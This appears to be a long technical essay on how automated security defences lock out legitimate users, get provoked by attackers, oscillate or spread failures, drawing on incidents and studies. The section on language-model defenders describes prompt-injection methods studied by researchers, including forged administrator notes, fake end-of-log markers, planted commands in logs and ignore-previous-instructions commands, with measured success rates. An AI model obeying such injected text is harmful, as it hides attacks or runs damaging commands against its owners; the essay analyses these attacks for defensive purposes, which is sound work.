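An anomaly detector flags unusual behaviour, so its false positives are concentrated among people who travel, work at night or connect through a privacy service. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent and random errors, each of the firm's 2,000 employees would lose access about once in 100 days. If all 20 daily errors fell on the same 100 employees, each of them would lose access one day in five, and the other 1,900 would never lose it. The average would still be 1 per cent, so a manager who looked only at the average would see no problem.

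Which legitimate users get locked out depends on what the detector treats as normal. If it compares employees with one another, it will flag a lone night worker every night. If it learns each person's own habits, like the early systems Axelsson described, it will soon accept the night shift. But it will still wrongly flag someone whose trips follow no pattern, or a new employee with no history.

A second check also fails to correct errors that come from a person's habits. If a second test were independent of the first and equally accurate, an account that failed both would have about a 91 per cent chance of being compromised. But if the payroll clerk's phone makes every login appear to come from abroad, checking the location again gives the same wrong answer, and the probability stays at 9 per cent. A defence that treats the two alarms as independent will overestimate the probability about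 tenfold and suspend the clerk.

Other errors lock out many people at once, for example when a network provider changes its addresses. The average false-positive rate over a year may be no higher, but each lockout lasts longer because users have to queue for the help desk.

The cost of a lockout also differs from person to person. The $100 price assumes a two-hour wait, but a contractor abroad who loses access on a Friday evening might wait until Monday and miss a job worth $2,000. At that price the threshold is 2,000/12,000, or about 17 per cent, so the defence should leave the contractor's account open at 9 per cent. If it uses a single average price, it suspends the account anyway. The people with the slowest appeals are therefore locked out when an accurate calculation would have left their accounts open, and their complaints may also take longest to reach whoever sets the price.

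### Asking for a new login first

A graduated response can avoid many of these lockouts. The defence starts with a mild action and moves to a stronger one only if the evidence gets worse. For the 22 flagged accounts, it might require a new login with a code from the employee's phone, and suspend only the accounts that fail.

All the figures in this example are invented. In the table below, the new login costs each legitimate user $5 in lost time, and one of the 20 fails it because of a lost phone or a flat battery. In the last row, accounts that pass also cannot change bank details or download large files for a day. This restriction costs each legitimate user another $10 and reduces the damage from a remaining intruder to $2,000.

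| Response to the 22 flagged accounts | Legitimate users suspended | Intruders left with access, on average | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | $20,000 |
| Suspend them all | 20 | 0 | $2,000 |
| New login that stops 80% of intruders | 1 | 0.4 | $4,200 |
| New login that stops 95% of intruders | 1 | 0.1 | $1,200 |
| New login that stops 80%, then a day of restrictions | 1 | 0.4 | $1,190 |

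The weaker login check is worse than suspending everyone, because about 2 per cent of the accounts that pass it still belong to intruders, which is above the 1 per cent threshold. With the stronger check the figure is about 0.5 per cent, so the defence can safely leave those accounts alone. The new login becomes the better choice once it stops about 91 per cent of intruders. Asking for the password again would stop far fewer, since a thief who stole the password can type it in. The restrictions limit what an intruder can do without changing the probability that there is one, which may be easier to achieve than a near-perfect check.

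*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, under which the defence delays its response to an alarm. This is another middle course between acting on every alarm, which is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring alarms, which makes the detector useless. Delay can help with stolen accounts because, as Axelsson noted, an intruder posing as a legitimate user may leave traces in many records, and further traces would strengthen the evidence. But the intruder stays inside in the meantime. That may be acceptable if they are slowly exploring the network, but not if they are about to copy the payroll file, which takes only minutes.

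### The shutdowns of October 2026

People sometimes lock out legitimate users deliberately. On 20 October 2026, details leaked on social media of two critical flaws in PHP that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation rushed out a fix the next day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that could not apply the fix or a temporary safeguard to consider taking systems offline.

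Graphic Online's *Websites taken down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took down several systems "as a precautionary measure until they can be safely patched". It also lists the BBC among the bodies that took pages offline. The websites of several programmes, including *Doctor Who*, were unavailable, although the BBC had not yet confirmed that PHP was the reason. Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026) covers a minister's statement to the House of Lords that 32 government services were offline on 22 October, mainly as a precaution. The Dutch government suspended DigiD, the login that residents use for many public services.

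Unlike in the account lockouts, the decision-makers in these shutdowns knew and accepted in advance that nearly everyone they turned away would be legitimate, and they were not trying to pick out intruders. They could also explain their decision and set a condition for reopening. Wikimedia warned on its status page of possible disruption and marked the work complete at 00:30 UTC on 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). About nine hours earlier, US users had filed some 3,200 outage reports, which the foundation did not link to the maintenance. The burden was uneven here too, because Wikimedia expected some services for volunteer developers to take longer to return.

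It is hard to tell whether the caution was worth it. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged at the end of October that a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted". There would have been few hacks if the danger had been exaggerated, but also if the shutdowns and rapid patching had worked. A site that went offline and escaped harm doesn't show which explanation is right, because it would have been safe from new attacks whether or not the danger was exaggerated.

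The useful comparison is with similar sites that stayed online without the fix during the same hours. Such sites may exist, since MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that many other countries intervened less drastically than the Netherlands. But some sites that stayed up had other protection, such as the stopgap filters that the internet company Cloudflare gave some of its customers, so they may already have been safer.

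Even good data on attacks can support opposite conclusions. Suppose that nine hours offline costs an organisation $4,000 and a break-in would cost $400,000. Going offline is then worthwhile if it prevents a break-in that had more than a 1 per cent chance. Ravie Lakshmanan's *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on 25 October that used the PHP flaws against firewalls. The attacker found about 19,000 exposed devices, got version details from about 5,000, picked 240 as targets and took full control of 25. That is 10 per cent of the targets, 0.5 per cent of the devices that answered, or 0.13 per cent of those exposed. Only the first figure is above the 1 per cent threshold, and none of them measures the risk to a website on 21 October, four days earlier and on different equipment.

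A fair judgement would also depend on what people knew on the day. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported that attempts had begun on 17 October, so a shutdown on the 21st came too late to stop the earliest ones. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reported that Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said on the 21st that no attacker had succeeded so far, but that he didn't expect this to last. An organisation that wrote down its estimates that morning (the chance of a break-in, the damage and the cost of each hour offline) could later check them against what happened elsewhere. A single emergency would reveal only a gross error, so the organisation would need a record of many to tell whether the dangers it had put at 1 per cent came true about one time in a hundred.

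## How can an attacker make a defence harm its owner?

An attacker who knows what triggers an automatic defence can trigger it deliberately so that the response harms the owner. This works whenever the trigger takes little effort to produce and the response does harm far out of proportion to that effort.

On an ordinary day, the detector at the firm with 2,000 staff accounts flags about 22 accounts, two of them stolen, and suspending them all is worthwhile. Suppose an attacker makes another 500 innocent accounts look suspicious. A flagged account then has only a 0.4 per cent chance of being stolen, which is below the 1 per cent threshold for suspension. If the defence keeps suspending every flagged account, it locks out about 520 innocent employees, at a cost of $52,000, to stop two thefts worth $20,000. If it recalculates and stops suspending them, the thieves keep the two stolen accounts.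 The attacker gains either way, because the firm measured its false-positive rate on ordinary days and the attacker can raise it at will.

### Failed logins

The simplest way for an attacker to make a defence harm its owner is to enter wrong passwords. Services limit failed logins so that an attacker can't keep guessing until one guess works. But if reaching the limit locks the account, anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner. A failed login is also poor evidence that the password was stolen, since it suggests that the person typing doesn't have it. The lock mainly protects against later guesses, so its value depends on how likely they are to succeed.

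NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for login systems, allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account with a single authenticator, such as a password or a code generator. The service must then disable that authenticator until the user links it to the account again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the need for account recovery. In its example of a six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

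Agencies may set a limit lower than 100 wrong guesses. A limit of five would cut the chance of guessing an account's code to 1 in 200,000, but five wrong guesses would then disable the account. A program could easily reach either limit. Locking all 2,000 of the firm's accounts would take 10,000 attempts under the lower limit and 200,000 under the higher one, so the higher limit mainly protects forgetful users from being locked out. But someone who made 100 guesses at every account would have about an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one code right, although they would usually need the account's password too.

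NIST lists optional measures that make malicious lockouts harder. A service can test whether a program is making the login attempts, though the test takes every user a little time. It can impose waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as the account nears its limit, but if the wait applies to the whole account, the owner has to wait too. It can also compare the IP address, location, timing and browser with what is normal for the user. The defence could then refuse a stranger's machine and still accept the payroll clerk's usual laptop, but it could also refuse the clerk when travelling with a new phone.

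Another NIST document, reproduced in csf.tools' *03.01.08*, explains that most automatic lockouts are temporary because of the potential for denial of service. If five failures lock an account for 15 minutes, an attacker needs about 480 failures a day to keep it locked. This is easy to automate, but the attacker has to keep going, which gives the firm time to notice. Access also returns soon after the attack stops.

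### Forged source addresses

The firm could block the address that the guesses come from and leave the account open. However, the sender of an internet packet fills in its source address and can enter someone else's. Replies then go to the wrong place, so a forged address is useless for two-way communication, but it works well for making someone else appear responsible.

In October 2024 someone used this method against Tor, a network of volunteer-run computers, called relays, that protects its users' privacy. According to the Tor Project's post *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the attacker sent connection requests that appeared to come from Tor relays. The requests looked like port scans, in which an intruder checks machines for open services, so automated systems sent abuse complaints to the relays' hosting companies. A few relays went offline temporarily. Users noticed no effect,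 and a joint investigation traced and shut down the source on 7 November. In comments below the post, relay operators reported that forged traffic was continuing. One wrote that a hosting company had closed a relay immediately, while another company had asked questions first.

A defence can avoid most of this by waiting for a completed connection. Opening one normally takes three messages, and the sender needs information from the second to write the third, so a completed connection is good evidence that the sender receives replies at the stated address. But the defence then ignores many real scans, which often stop after the first message.

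### Wireless networks that disconnect their own users

Wireless networks are especially exposed to forged packets because anyone within radio range can send them. *The 'Michael' Vulnerability* (Stone, 2002) described an early example in Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA), a security standard that was about to come into use. As a protection against attack, a WPA network would shut itself down when it received two unauthorised packets in quick succession. Observers pointed out that an attacker could keep sending such packets to cause repeated shutdowns. Attackers could already jam a wireless network with a strong radio signal, but the protective shutdown let them disable it with only a few packets.

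The later standard 802.11i had a similar gap. *Security Analysis and Improvements for IEEE 802.11i*, by He and Mitchell, found that the standard could protect confidentiality and integrity well but allowed several denial-of-service attacks because its design did not emphasise availability.

Specially crafted packets caused some wireless access points, the devices that connect users to a wireless network, to harm their own users. *Autoimmunity Disorder in Wireless LANs* (Ahmad, Vartak and Murthy, 2008), presented at the hacker conference DEF CON by employees of the security company AirTight Networks, gave eight examples from commercial and open-source access points. It compared the problem to a disease in which the immune system attacks healthy tissue. The examples came from selected products, so they don't indicate how common the fault was.

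Ahmad and colleagues also presented an attack on networks protected by 802.11w, a standard meant to prevent denial of service. Under 802.11w, a laptop can check that an order to disconnect came from the access point, so an outsider can't forge one. The check doesn't help if the outsider tricks the access point into sending the order, because the order is then genuine.

### Small disturbances at the right moment

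Some defences adjust continuously to the load on a system, and an attacker can exploit the time they take to settle. The attacker disturbs the target briefly, lets it recover and disturbs it again, instead of keeping it overloaded. Mina Guirguis, Azer Bestavros and Ibrahim Matta of Boston University named this a reduction-of-quality attack and measured its "potency" as the damage divided by the attacker's effort.

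Guirguis, Bestavros and Matta applied the idea to a shared network link in *Exploiting the Transients of Adaptation for RoQ Attacks on Internet Resources*. Most internet senders cut their transmission rate sharply when packets go missing, then raise it slowly. A short burst of traffic therefore makes many senders slow down together, and part of the link stays idle after the burst ends. In one simulation, an attacker using about 2 per cent of the link's capacity deprived legitimate users of about a quarter of it. The attacker's average traffic was no heavier than anyone else's, so a search for unusually heavy users would not have found the attacker.

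A second study, *Reduction of Quality (RoQ) Attacks on Internet End-Systems* by Guirguis, Bestavros and colleagues, tested a web server with an admission controller, which turns requests away to prevent overload. The attacker sends a burst of requests while the controller is admitting nearly everyone. The server runs short of memory and slows down, and the controller then refuses legitimate requests until the server has recovered.

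In the laboratory, each attack request caused the server to refuse eight legitimate ones, so a burst of 800 led to about 6,400 refusals. The ratio rose above 18 when the controller used measurements that were a minute old, because it admitted more of the burst before reacting. A mathematical model gave a ratio of more than 100. In the model, only the controller could relieve the server, whereas in the laboratory the operating system would start killing processes under severe overload. The team kept the load moderate to avoid this, and treated the laboratory ratios as lower bounds.

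Guirguis and colleagues found a cost in every defence they considered:

- Raising the controller's gain, which is how strongly it reacts to a given error, reduced the damage. It also made the controller react to minor changes in ordinary traffic.
- A fixed limit on simultaneous requests prevents the worst overload but can leave the server underused.
- Holding excess requests in a queue avoids refusals, but users wait longer and other software may give up on the server.

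On the network link, senders could slow down less or recover faster, but then they would no longer settle on fair shares of the capacity.

### Fraud and persuasion

All these attacks trigger the defence without changing the policy its owner set. Chess and colleagues warned in 2003, under the heading "Fraud and persuasion", that an attacker might change the policy itself. In their example, an intruder in a conventional system plants code that emails a secret file to a certain address. The leak stops if the address stops working or a gateway blocks the message. In an autonomic system, the intruder could instead add a policy that requires regular delivery of the file. The system would then use everything at its disposal to deliver the file, and would look for another route whenever one failed.

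They also argued that a written policy can make a system safer if intruders cannot alter it. If an intruder changes only the code that does the ordinary work, the autonomic manager can still block the leak because the policy forbids it. An abstract goal such as "keep the network secure" protects less because it gives the manager little to check an action against.

An attacker who cannot change the policy can still feed the system false information. Chess and colleagues called protection against this "still a mostly unsolved problem". In the short term, they expected systems to rely only on sources that a person had declared trustworthy.

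### Language models that read the attacker's words

When the defender is a language model, false information can work like a change of policy, because the model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes one such defender, which turns logs and alerts directly into a sequence of response actions. Attackers write part of those logs, which record the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. They can include instructions to the model in that text, a technique called prompt injection.

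Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether such text could hide an attack from GPT-4o mini, a small and by then old model. They gave it synthetic logs with 120 malicious entries for each combination of attack, defence and task. When the model had to classify entries, a command to ignore its previous instructions never worked, but a forged note from a security administrator led it to label 68 per cent of the malicious entries harmless. That fell to 15 per cent when the researchers marked each log field and told the model to treat its contents as untrusted data. Summaries were easier to corrupt. A forged end-of-log marker followed by a reassuring verdict succeeded in 96 per cent of cases, usually because the model left out the attack or played it down. Averaged over all attacks and tasks, the success rate was 26.6 per cent without defences and 11.8 per cent with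 the strongest one.

That model could only give advice, but *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models tools for running commands. Shah planted 32 malicious messages in cloud logs and error reports and ran five trials of each, with a test system that intercepted the commands before they could do harm. When told to investigate and fix problems, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command in 86.2 per cent of trials and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Sonnet still issued other dangerous commands in 19.4 per cent of trials, although it identified most of the planted messages as attacks. Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 messages and Google's caught none, yet both detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format.

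An instruction not to carry out any fixes brought the rate below 2 per cent for seven of the eight models, while Llama's remained at 30 per cent. This instruction has a serious drawback for a self-protecting system, because the system can no longer respond automatically. All eight models had newer rivals by late 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current products. The variation between models is probably a more lasting result, and it means that an owner could change the risk enormously by replacing one model with another.

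A planted message can mislead a defence without looking like an order. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues studied agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They showed that an outsider with no special access can cause errors that put a plausible but false diagnosis into the system's logs, along with a harmful remedy, such as going back to an older version of a database with a known security flaw. The agent is still trying to repair the fault, as its owner intended, and chooses the remedy because it appears to do that. The attack worked on agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and could evade filters from Microsoft and Meta. Unlike this attack, earlier ones on trained network defenders assumed an intruder who was already inside.

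Attackers can also provoke false positives in the safeguards that screen users' requests to language models. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) inserted about 30 characters of harmless-looking text into the template that a user's software adds to each request. The safeguard Llama Guard 3 then blocked over 97 per cent of legitimate requests. An attacker must first get the text into the template, for instance by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious template.

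### What the remedies cost

*Authenticated evidence* is the most direct protection against forgery. A digital signature on a log can prove which machine recorded an event and that nobody has altered the record since. The contents can still be false, because even an uncompromised server will sign a record that includes text supplied by the attacker. The defence therefore also needs to track which parts of each record came from outsiders.

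Pasquini and colleagues built a tool that uses this distinction to clean the records before the agent reads them. It blocked their attacks without reducing the agent's performance on established tests of fault repair. In security work, cleaning could make the agent miss more attacks, because the outsider's text is often the evidence. For example, a malicious database command may be in the web address the intruder requested. Crude cleaning may also give little protection. When Pandey and Bhujang added a keyword filter to their marked fields, the forged administrator's note succeeded in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 15 per cent without the filter, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

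*Independent confirmation* means requiring a second piece of evidence before a severe action. A second detector as accurate as the firm's first would remove nearly all the false alarms, and the pair would still catch 98 per cent of thefts. If the second detector caught only 70 per cent, the pair would catch 69 per cent. These figures assume that the detectors make errors independently, an assumption that fails if one attacker can write the evidence for both. A human reviewer who reads only the agent's account of a corrupted log isn't independent either, and Pasquini and colleagues designed their false remedies to look realistic to a person. Confirmation also delays the response to a real intruder. Shah suggests letting an agent read data freely, requiring approval for changes and blocking the most dangerous commands, which would limit the delay to actions that can do damage.

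*Randomised responses* make a defence harder to predict, but they do little against attackers who can trigger alarms easily. If the firm suspended a random half of its flagged accounts, an attacker could provoke twice as many alarms with very little effort, and half of the detected thieves would keep their access. Random timing looks more useful against timed disturbances, since the attacker has to strike just as the system recovers. It would make the attack less efficient but wouldn't prevent it, because, as Guirguis and colleagues point out, an attacker could send a few requests and see how many the server accepts.

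*A cap on total damage* works even when the defence acts on the false evidence. Suppose the firm allows 20 automatic suspensions an hour, which is as many as its help desk can reverse. Provoked lockouts then cost the firm at most about $2,000 an hour. But an attacker can use up the 20 suspensions on decoys and then exploit a stolen account for the rest of the hour. Suspending the most suspicious accounts first would help, but the defence would have to wait and compare alarms before acting.

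The firm must also decide what happens once the defence reaches the cap. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes the same choice for language-model guards that check an agent's actions. Attackers can trap these guards in very long reasoning, and a guard that reaches a limit on its effort must either let the unchecked action through or refuse a legitimate user. The firm has a milder option. It can demand a new login from every flagged account above the cap. At $5 each, 500 provoked alarms would cost about $2,500 in lost time instead of $50,000, though employees who fail the check would have to queue at the help desk.

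## Why do automatic defences oscillate or spread a failure?

A defence can harm its owner even when nobody is deliberately triggering it, because each response changes the measurements that determine the next one. If the defence reacts too strongly or too late, it oscillates between blocking too much and too little. In other cases, the response adds to the original problem, and the failure spreads or outlasts its cause.

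### A defence that overcorrects

Suppose the firm also runs a public website. Its defence blocks internet addresses to keep suspicious requests at about 600 a minute. The target is well above zero because many suspicious requests come from real customers who travel or use privacy services.

Let *e* be the gap between observed and acceptable suspicious traffic. A positive gap means that too much is getting in. A negative gap means that the defence is refusing more than it should, including real customers. Let *B* be the number of requests a minute that blocking one more address removes, and let *K* be the gain, here the number of addresses the defence blocks for each request in the gap. In minute *k* the defence blocks *K* × *e*(*k*) more addresses, which removes *BK* × *e*(*k*) requests. The gap one minute later is therefore

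*e*(*k*+1) = (1 − *BK*) × *e*(*k*).

The gap shrinks towards zero when *BK* is between 0 and 2. When *BK* is between 0 and 1, the gap shrinks without overshooting. Between 1 and 2, the defence overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to correct.

If *B* is 2.5 and *K* is 0.6, *BK* is 1.5. Starting from a gap of 100, the defence blocks 60 addresses, which removes 150 requests and leaves a gap of −50. It then lifts 30 blocks, and the gap goes to 25 and then to −12.5. Some customers lose access for a minute, but the swings soon die out.

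### The same defence, one minute late

Now suppose the logs take a minute to reach the defence, so that it always acts on the previous minute's gap:

*e*(*k*+1) = *e*(*k*) − *BK* × *e*(*k*−1).

This version settles only when *BK* is between 0 and 1, so a gain that was safe with fresh measurements can now be too high. In the table, the gap is 100 at the start and was also 100 a minute earlier.

| Minute | Actual gap | Gap the defence acts on | Response | What users experience |
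|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | Blocks 60 addresses | The site works, with slightly too much hostile traffic |
| 1 | −50 | 100 | Blocks 60 more | Some real customers can't get in |
| 2 | −200 | −50 | Lifts 30 blocks | Many more customers can't get in |
| 3 | −125 | −200 | Lifts 120 blocks | Some customers return, but many are still shut out |
| 4 | 175 | −125 | Lifts 75 more | Customers return, and so do attackers |
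| 5 | 362.5 | 175 | Blocks 105 addresses | Hostile traffic is far above its starting level and may slow the site for everyone |

The first 60 blocks were more than enough, but the defence added another 60 because its measurements did not yet reflect the first 60. It later lifted too many blocks for the same reason. The swings keep growing. By minute 8 the gap is about −594, so the defence admits only about 6 suspicious requests a minute when 600 would be acceptable. A real defence can't refuse more traffic than it receives or lift more blocks than it has imposed, so it would alternate between blocking almost everything and blocking almost nothing.

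A lower gain prevents this, and control engineers have methods for choosing one. With *BK* at 0.5 and the same delay, the gap goes from 100 to 50, 0, −25, −25 and −12.5, and then fades. But the first correction takes two minutes instead of one, which gives an attacker more time.

The owner chooses *K*, but *B* depends on the traffic. Blocking a home computer may remove one request a minute, while blocking an address that a mobile network shares among its customers may remove hundreds. With *K* at 0.6 and measurements a minute late, the defence is stable when *B* is 1 and unstable when *B* is 2.5. A defence that passed its tests can therefore start to oscillate when the traffic changes, even with the same software.

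### Thresholds that flip

Many defences have only two settings. Suppose the website demands a code from every customer's phone whenever more than 5 per cent of logins fail. Password-guessing programs can't supply the code, so they stop, and the failure rate drops to 2 per cent. The defence then withdraws the demand and the programs return. The website ends up asking customers for a code one minute and not the next.

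A hard threshold acts like an extremely high gain at the threshold and no gain elsewhere. If the threshold is 5 per cent, a rise in the failure rate from 4.9 to 5.1 per cent changes the treatment of every customer, but a further rise to 50 per cent has no effect. If the failure rate normally hovers around 5 per cent, random variation alone will switch the demand on and off.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing capacity to other companies, uses load balancers to share incoming requests among servers. Automatic health checks remove any server that fails and restore it once it passes. In October 2025, some healthy servers alternately failed and passed these checks, so they were repeatedly removed and restored. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that new servers had entered service before their network settings had fully reached them.

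The alternation also overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, which triggered an automatic failover (a switch away from a location that appears to have failed). The failover took more capacity out of service. AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Pacific time. At 9:36 its engineers disabled the automatic failover and brought all the healthy servers back, which ended the connection errors. They turned the failover on again at 2:09 p.m., after the underlying problems cleared. These checks guarded against faults rather than intruders, but Kephart and Chess's definition of self-protection includes both.

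### Two controllers working against each other

Two defences that are each stable alone can be unstable together, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem. Suppose the firm and its hosting company both block addresses in response to the same gap, each with fresh measurements and a *BK* of 1.2. Either one alone would change a gap of 100 to −20 and then to 4. When both act, they remove 240 requests, so the gap goes to −140, then 196, and keeps growing in size.

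*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes a similar conflict between controllers with different jobs. Every minute, one company's load balancer moves requests away from the busier of its two servers. The company that owns the machines also adjusts them every minute, speeding up busy processors and slowing down idle ones to save power. If one server is slightly overloaded, it both receives less work and becomes faster, so it ends up more underused than it had been overused. Both controllers then make a larger correction the other way. Eventually all the work moves back and forth between the two servers, and half the capacity is always idle. Ford called the example "perhaps contrived", but the lasting difficulty is that engineers usually check stability by examining all the interacting controllers, while cloud companies have commercial reasons to keep theirs secret.

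*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at an unnamed gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it regular messages, known as heartbeats, to confirm that it was working. If a server's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one.

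After several servers crashed, the failure continued in a loop:

1. The remaining servers had to take on more work and became too busy to send heartbeats.
2. The manager treated them as crashed. It ordered them to sleep, which took effect at once, and ordered replacements to wake, which took longer.
3. With fewer servers active in the meantime, more of them became overloaded and missed their heartbeats.
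4. The replacements finally woke, but the earlier servers were now asleep, so the replacements became overloaded too.

The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered. Farahbakhsh and colleagues worked from the company's internal account, which outsiders can't check, but they reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 40 servers. In their redesign, the manager keeps an apparently dead server active until replacements have had time to start.

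Waiting for a replacement before isolating a machine would be harder to use as a remedy in security. When a machine stops responding, a defence may isolate it because an intruder might have disabled its monitoring software. An overloaded machine can look the same, but waiting could leave an intruder connected.

### An opponent who also learns

An attacker who adapts to the defence can keep it oscillating even if its measurements are fresh and its gain is moderate. Suppose the firm can run strict checks on either its website or its remote-access service, but not both. When the attacker targets the website, the defence moves the checks there. The attacker switches to remote access, the defence follows, and the attacker returns to the website. Customers and employees alternately face the strict checks, and the attacker regularly finds a service with weak ones.

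The defence can't end this chase by always guarding the same entrance, because the attacker will prefer the other one. It could instead choose at random, with odds that give the attacker no reason to prefer either entrance. But a defence that learns mainly from the latest attacks may never settle on those odds.

Kephart pointed out in 2005 that traditional guarantees of convergence, meaning that a learning agent will settle on a stable policy, assume the agent learns alone in an unchanging environment. When several agents learn at once and affect one another, each changes the environment for the others, and they may never converge. Kephart was writing about cooperating parts of one system. Convergence seems even less assured against an attacker, who wants the defence to fail. Kephart also noted that an ordinary single-agent learning method sometimes works when each agent uses one, although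 researchers had little understanding of when. Kephart's argument therefore shows that endless adaptation is possible, but not how often it happens.

### Failures that keep themselves going

An oscillating defence repeatedly overshoots its target, so users regain access from time to time. In a self-reinforcing failure, each response pushes the system further in the same direction, so the system may stay down even after the original cause has gone.

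In *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) drew on years of operating large systems to give engineers a common framework for such cases. A metastable failure begins with a trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, and a sustaining effect keeps the system overloaded after the trigger ends. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because such problems were already well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

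Repeated requests are the standard example. In a simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, a server could answer 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Any unanswered request was sent again every four steps, so 20 waiting requests produced five repeats per step and used up the server's spare capacity. The server recovered from a short surge, but after a longer one the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30, because the server was spending much of its time on repeats of requests it had already answered.

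A harmful oscillation is also metastable if it sustains itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues classify the gaming platform's swings as metastable because the swings outlasted the crashes that started them.

During the AWS outage of October 2025, one automatic system got stuck without oscillating. The company's database service failed, and a system that manages physical servers could not renew its leases, the temporary records it needs before it can start new work on a machine. The database recovered at 2:25 a.m., but the system had so many leases to renew that they expired before it could finish, and each failed attempt created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this. From 4:14 a.m. its engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines to clear the queues, and by 5:28 a.m. the system had renewed every lease.

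A defence can create the same kind of loop through its own lockouts. Suppose the firm suspends an account, the owner's phone keeps trying to log in, and the detector counts these failures against everyone who shares the same office internet address. If each suspension causes an average of 0.5 more, 100 mistaken suspensions grow to a total of 200 and then stop. If each causes 1.2 more, the number grows until the defence runs out of accounts to suspend, even if the firm corrects the mistake behind the first 100.

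*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that metastable failures happen outside the laboratory. The researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports, added one case from inside Twitter, and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the failures studied. Engineers' mistakes and hidden software bugs accounted for about 45 per cent of the triggers. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days.

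These figures don't measure how common metastable failures are among all outages, because Huang and colleagues deliberately looked for signs of them, mostly in incidents serious enough for a public report. Some reports also lacked enough detail to confirm a sustaining effect, so the researchers had to use their judgement. The evidence is stronger on how severe these failures are, and on the finding that removing the trigger often doesn't end them.

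In over 55 per cent of the cases, engineers directly reduced the load, for example by dropping requests. A self-protecting system's owner may need to do the equivalent by suspending the automatic response, as AWS did with its failover. If the response is also keeping an intruder out, the owner has to choose between letting the lockout continue and having less protection for a period.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

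Automatic recovery also helped spread the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day. Most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not reach their mailboxes.

In its final post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) traced the outage to a defect in Windows that had been present for months without causing visible trouble. The defect made the gateway servers through which users connect to Exchange Online stop responding under increased load. It was exposed when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft said that these conditions together were within normal operating limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect.

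As gateway servers stopped responding during a global Microsoft outage, the service automatically sent their traffic to healthy servers around the world, "expanding and accelerating the impact". Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which drew on the company's preliminary report, said that more than 80 per cent of the gateway servers were unresponsive in under two hours. If all their traffic had moved to the remaining 20 per cent, each of those would have carried five times its usual share. Separations between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate problem prevented this. About three hours into the outage, Microsoft determined that the heavy load came from the loss of servers, not from a rise in total traffic.

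The restarted servers became unresponsive again when traffic reached them. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains that requests had built up and swamped each server as it returned. Engineers began rolling out a fix at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and brought servers back in batches. Teams and SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, had partially recovered by moving their traffic to other gateways, but Exchange Online was too large to do the same.

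The outage was clearly a cascading failure, but it only partly fits the definition of a metastable one. The accumulated requests acted as a sustaining effect, but the defect remained on the servers until engineers installed the fix. The outage therefore doesn't show whether the failure would have continued without the defect.

The redistribution of traffic was automatic recovery, not a defence overreacting to an attack. Microsoft confirmed that no cyberattack had caused the incident and also ruled out AI tooling. The outage still weakened the company's security services. Some administrators had trouble deleting quarantined messages, and a system that acts on malicious emails after delivery lacked up-to-date threat information.

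A security response can spread a failure in the same way, because isolating a suspicious server moves its work to others. Suppose the firm has 100 equally busy servers, and its defence isolates any server whose traffic rises more than 10 per cent above normal. If it isolates nine servers for other reasons, traffic on the remaining 91 rises by 9.9 per cent and the defence isolates no more. Isolating a tenth would put traffic on the remaining 90 at 11.1 per cent above normal, and the defence would isolate them all.

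## What can stability analysis guarantee?

A defence is stable if it returns to an acceptable state after a disturbance, such as a burst of hostile traffic or a batch of false positives, and stays there. If engineers have equations that describe the system correctly, they can prove that it will settle, without having to test every case.

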